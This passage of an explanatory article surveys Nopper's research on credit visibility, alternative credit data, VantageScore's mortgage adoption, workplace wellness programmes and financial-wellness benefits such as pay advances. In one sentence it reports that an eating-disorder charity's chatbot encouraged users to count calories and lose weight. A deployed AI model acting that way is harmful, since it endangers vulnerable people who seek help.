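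Some behavioural data does predict repayment, though. Tobias Berg and three colleagues studied customers of a German furniture retailer that let people buy now and pay later. According to the summary of their 2020 paper in *Digital Footprints and Behavioral Data*, ten simple traces that customers left online, such as the type of device they used, together matched or beat a credit bureau score at separating those who repaid from those who did not.

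It does less damage to Nopper's argument, because better prediction raises some people's scores and lowers others'. A person's choice of phone may partly indicate their income, so a lender could make fewer mistakes overall while charging poor customers more. The visibility penalty depends on whose scores rise and whose fall, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

The CFPB has also cut its estimate of the number of credit invisible adults in 2010, from 25.9 million to 13.5 million, in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025). The bureau's original sample had left out files that contained only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. Most of the people dropped from that count moved into the unscored group, which rose to 29.7 million, so the combined total fell only slightly, to about 43 million. By 2020 there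 were 7.0 million credit invisible adults and roughly 25 million with unscored files. In American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was*, the former CFPB research head David Silberman called the error material to the original estimate.

Nopper used the official figures of the time, and their later correction offers some support to both sides. The files missing from the sample were mainly those with only collections or closed accounts. Many people whom policymakers had described as invisible were therefore already visible, some only through a debt that had gone to a collector. This looks a lot like a visibility penalty that arose without any new data. An advocate of alternative data could answer that such people have the most to gain from adding ten years of rent payments to their files. The correction has no breakdown by race, so it cannot be used to update the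 racial comparison that much of her argument relies on.

### VantageScore in the mortgage market

The Credit Score Competition Act became part of a larger banking law in 2018. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac approved VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO score, FICO 10T, in 2022, according to *Credit Scores*, a page from their federal regulator, FHFA. They began to accept VantageScore 4.0 from a limited group of lenders in April 2026 and from all approved lenders on 9 September. They do not yet accept FICO 10T. The regulator says that both models can use rent payments and that they predict default better than the older FICO score.

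Lenders adopted VantageScore quickly. Bolivar (2026) reported in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* that it appeared in 37% of September's applications in Fannie Mae's automated system. By the end of November, it had over 20% of the market for mortgages packaged into securities, according to Rodriguez (2026) in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*.

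Nopper was right that VantageScore stood to gain, and the company's language has hardly changed. When the regulator announced the policy in July 2025, VantageScore (2025) praised competition and promised wider access to mortgages for millions of Americans. The bureaus also keep their role, because the lender letter *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (Fannie Mae 2026) requires a lender that chooses the new score to request it from all three.

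The gain for borrowers is harder to see in these figures. An application with a VantageScore may come from someone who already had a good FICO score. Fannie Mae's existing rules for people without scores still apply, and lenders must use the older FICO score when a person reviews the loan by hand instead of using Fannie Mae's software. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published past scores under the new models for loans they acquired from April 2013, which lets researchers compare how well the models predicted default. But the data covers only people who got a mortgage, so it leaves out applicants whom the old score kept from getting one.

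## Research on wellness programmes at work

Employers and their contractors also collect data on people who have never applied for a loan, and Nopper wrote two publications on this subject for Data & Society. She wrote the first, a primer on the history, regulation and industry behind workplace wellness programmes, with the research analyst Eve Zelickson while she was a member of the organisation's Labor Futures team. The second, which she wrote alone, is a report on programmes that deal with workers' money, and draws on fifty interviews.

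### The "win-win" story

Nopper and Zelickson (2023), in the primer *Wellness Capitalism*, describe two main types of programme. Employee assistance programmes help with problems such as alcoholism. Employee wellness programmes reward staff for trying to improve their health, for instance by exercising more. Supporters of both tell what the primer calls a "win-win" story, in which workers become healthier and employers save money.

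In Data & Society's *What's at Stake in Wellness Capitalism* (2023), an interview with Nopper and Zelickson, Nopper said the story also suits the government. It promises lower healthcare spending while doing little to restrain insurers. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, for example, raised the maximum reward or penalty most employers could attach to health targets from 20% to 30% of the cost of insurance cover. Nopper and Zelickson call the resulting system "wellness capitalism", a model of public health in which the state, employers and a wellness industry monitor workers' behaviour to improve society's health.

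Penalties are hard to reconcile with the claim that workplace wellness programmes benefit everyone. A member of West Virginia's insurance plan for public employees told The New Republic about a letter that set limits for blood glucose and waist size. Anyone who did not meet them faced an extra $500 on their deductible, the amount a patient pays before insurance starts. In 2018 the plan's board announced that it would raise premiums and enrol everyone in a programme run by the insurer Humana. Anger over these changes helped cause the statewide teachers' strike that year.

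The evidence that programmes improve health is weak. In the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study, researchers offered a programme to a randomly chosen part of a university's staff and compared them with the rest. They studied more than 4,800 people and measured 39 outcomes, including productivity, job satisfaction and health spending. According to strategy+business' *Why Corporate Wellness Programs Fall Short*, only two improved: the share of staff who had ever had a health screening, which the programme itself provided, and the share who thought management cared about health and safety.

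The same study helps to explain why many employers believe their programmes work. Staff who chose to join were already healthier and had lower medical bills than those who stayed out, so simply comparing the two groups makes a programme look effective even if it does nothing. Some other results are more favourable. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation under Noncompliance in the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study* (2024), a reanalysis of the Illinois data, cites a large employer whose programme reduced hospital stays, though not costs, within two years, and a small employer where workers whose health improved became more productive. MIT Sloan's *Understanding the Corporate Wellness Industry* (2026), a review that includes randomised trials, still finds rigorous evidence "surprisingly limited" and often at odds with widely cited claims.

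Nopper thinks research on whether programmes pay for themselves is valuable, but her main objection is political. She says that presenting the programmes as a win-win hides the unequal power of employers and workers, and gives employers more control over health services without changing working conditions. Gordon Hull and Frank Pasquale had already argued in *Toward a Critical Theory of Corporate Wellness* (2018) that programmes which fail to save money still give employers more control over staff. Nopper and Zelickson focus more on the government's role and the companies that handle the data.

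Her objection would apply even to a programme that improved health, but readers would then have to weigh it against that benefit. The disappointing trial results therefore strengthen her case.

### The benefits maze

A large company might offer more than ten health and wellness benefits, each from a different vendor with its own privacy policy and rules for sharing data and referring workers elsewhere. Nopper and Zelickson call this network the benefits maze. A worker who signs up for a meditation app, a step counter and online therapy may have no practical way to find out which companies hold which data.

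As an example of what employers can see, Zelickson told Data & Society that administrators of MoveSpring, an app meant to encourage exercise, can view each user's daily steps and active minutes and filter the list to find the least active people. Nopper made a related point about team-building apps that display people's activity to colleagues. In *A checkup on privacy risks posed by digital wellness benefits* (McCarty Carino, 2023), an interview for the radio programme Marketplace, she asked what happens to someone who does the job well but looks like a poor team player on such an app.

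This could lead to lifestyle discrimination, in which an employer treats people worse because of how they live outside work. According to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *What is “Wellness Capitalism”?*, the primer quotes the American Civil Liberties Union's view that "the most common victims" are smokers and fat people. Nopper also worries about criminal prosecution. American states have prosecuted people over HIV, drug use and abortion, so records from a fertility app or counselling service could be dangerous to the person they describe.

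The Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a US federal law, covers only some medical information, although many Americans assume that HIPAA protects all of it. The rule applies to "covered entities", mainly health insurers and most healthcare providers, and to companies that handle data for them. According to guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services, *HIPAA Privacy and Security and Workplace Wellness Programs*, information collected through a wellness programme is protected if the programme is part of a group health plan, but not if the employer offers it directly, though other laws may then apply.

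Zelickson said that outsiders know little about what happens to the data next. Companies do not want to discuss their technology with researchers, and their privacy policies do not make clear where the data goes. McCarty Carino added that a team at Duke University had found data brokers legally selling details of people's health concerns and diagnoses, sometimes with names and addresses. This shows that such data is sold, but not that any of it comes from workplace programmes.

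Zelickson also criticised the industry's use of AI. In both interviews she brought up the National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, which had encouraged people to count calories and lose weight, and argued that companies should not use similar products to handle sensitive situations. She thought it was unclear how many of the vendors advertising AI in 2023 really used it.

Nopper and Zelickson want new rules on workers' privacy and discrimination, but they do not think regulation is enough, because it would leave employers in charge of services they believe should be public. Nopper cites W.E.B. Du Bois, who argued in the mid-twentieth century that the state should plan for pandemics, pay for medical research and employ health workers.

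She does not oppose all data collection. When Data & Society asked about contact tracing and vaccination during the pandemic, she replied that protecting workers, the people they meet and the environment "is going to require some data collection", and that employers would have to work with the state and public health bodies. She said the primer raised the question of how to do this more than it answered it. One possible dividing line is whether the data is about the workplace or the worker's habits. An injury log or an air monitor can reveal a danger that the employer has to fix, while a step counter mostly leaves it to workers to change their own behaviour. Contact tracing is harder to classify, since it records people's movements to protect others.

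### Money as a health problem

In *Medicalizing Inequity*, Nopper (2024) examines financial wellness, the trend of treating people's finances as a form of health they can improve through better habits, choices and psychology. Employers promote it through budgeting tools, loans, savings schemes and new ways to get paid. As of November 2025, the report was the newest of her publications that the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies listed.

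Nopper sees the trend as part of the medicalization of inequity, by which she means treating differences in power, capital and status as health problems of individuals or communities, and applying methods from medicine and public health to them. Suppose a warehouse worker cannot save because rent takes half of every pay cheque. The staff of a financial wellness programme might blame poor saving habits and recommend an app. A union might conclude that the pay is too low, but raising it would cost the employer much more than the app.

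Workplace financial wellness programmes had official support well before Nopper wrote about them. In a letter in the CFPB's *Financial wellness at work* (August 2014), Richard Cordray, then the bureau's director, hoped that employers would help workers improve their security by developing "the financial skills they need". The letter praised Delaware's "Stand by Me", a partnership between the state and private organisations, as a model for others.

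Nopper's third term, financial health surveillance, means monitoring people's money and economic behaviour the way public health agencies monitor disease. An agency collects reports of cases, works out who is at risk and decides where to step in. A benefits company can do something similar with overdrafts and missed bills. The danger resembles the visibility penalty in her work on credit, except that the company learning about someone's money troubles may be working for their employer.

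Her fifty interviewees worked in financial reform, labour organising, law and public health. People in these jobs may see contracts, complaints and new products that an ordinary worker would not, which makes them useful for identifying risks, but their accounts do not show how often workers come to harm. The people most likely to know what data reaches a manager work in human resources or at the companies that sell benefits. Neither is among the four fields, though some interviewees may have had experience of both. In her research on Korean banks, Nopper had gone to the lenders for this kind of inside knowledge.

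### How a pay advance could cause harm

Pay advances, which the industry calls earned wage access, are a good test of her argument because they are common and fairly easy to follow. Someone halfway through a two-week pay period has earned a week's wages but has not yet been paid. A company advances part of that money and takes it back on payday. According to the University of Washington (2025), such companies provided $32 billion to about 10 million workers in 2022, an average of about $3,200 each.

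Some companies connect to the employer's payroll system. Others deal directly with the worker, estimate wages from earlier pay stubs or deposits, and require permission to withdraw the advance and any fees from the worker's bank account. Companies typically recover 97% of what they advance.

A worker who takes $100 of their pay one week early for a $4 fee pays 4% for the week, or about 208% a year, and their next pay cheque is $104 smaller. If that leaves them short again, they may take another advance. Doing this every week costs $208 a year. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which campaigns for borrowers, says these advances take hundreds of dollars a year from low wages, and that companies design them to avoid the legal definitions of "loans" and "interest".

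Whether a worker loses money by taking an advance depends on the alternative. A payday lender often charges about $15 to lend $100 for two weeks, so an occasional advance can save money. According to UNC Greensboro's *Blog Post on Employee Financial Wellness Programs by Dr. Mathieu Despard* (2021), Despard, who studied these programmes for more than four years, thinks one of their advantages is that they offer an alternative to predatory payday loans. But a worker who would otherwise have waited until Friday loses $4.

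Each advance also creates a record of when the worker ran out of money and how much they needed. If the company works through payroll, the employer may be able to see some of this record, depending on the contract. A hypothetical manager who knew that a worker was short of cash before every payday would also know that the worker could hardly afford to refuse a shift or quit. Nopper warns in general terms that employers may learn and document more about workers' financial lives, and that this data could be used against workers. Finding out how often this happens would require the contracts and the data that companies pass to employers.

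Nopper also warns that workers may become indebted to their bosses, though the employer is not always the lender. A guide from the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, describes employer-sponsored loans in which a credit union or other financial institution lends the money. The employer does not decide who qualifies or pay for defaults, but it does deduct the repayments from wages. Employers who tested the loans said that fewer staff left or missed work unexpectedly. The loans may have helped people through emergencies such as a broken-down car, but some may also have stayed because they were afraid to change jobs while they still owed money.

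### The case for financial benefits

Supporters of financial wellness accept some of this criticism. *Well-Being in the Workplace* (Bahl and Patil, 2025), a brief from the Financial Health Network, reports that businesses spend nearly $90 billion a year on wellness while burnout gets worse. The Citi Foundation funded the brief, and the project's advisory council includes executives from two bankers' associations, so Bahl and Patil had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures. They think programmes fail because many workers lack a stable financial base, and they want employers to provide one.

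Bahl and Patil's strongest example is a two-year study of short-haul truck drivers by Carrie Leana and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh. Drivers who joined an emergency savings programme reported less financial stress, and their driving citations fell by 87% the following year. The programme cost about $100,000 a year. A truck accident with an injury or death costs at least $148,000 on average, so Bahl and Patil say that preventing one would pay for the programme.

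An 87% fall is very large, but it was measured among drivers who had joined the programme. People who sign up to save may already be trying to get their lives in order, and the Illinois trial shows how misleading results from such a group can be. The fall was also in citations, so the saving on accidents is a projection. But the Illinois programme did not test emergency savings, so its failure is weak evidence against them.

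Bahl and Patil also cite a 2024 Oxford study by William Fleming, which found no evidence that mindfulness courses and wellness apps benefit employees. Fleming compared British workers at a single point in time, which provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Bahl and Patil conclude from this and similar research that higher wages, affordable benefits, predictable schedules and responsive managers do more for well-being.

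Nopper could agree with most of that list, but it counts against part of her argument. Bahl and Patil sort households into "Financially Healthy", "Coping" and "Vulnerable", the medical language she objects to, and then use it to argue for better pay, so the language need not lead to an app. The risk is that employers adopt the categories and the data collection without raising pay.

Aspen Digital, which held workshops on these tools in early 2023, takes a position between the two. It thinks the tools may improve workers' financial security but could do more harm as companies combine data into more detailed profiles. On that view, the details of each benefit matter a great deal. For example, an employer could pay into a driver's emergency savings account without ever seeing the balance or what the driver spends it on.
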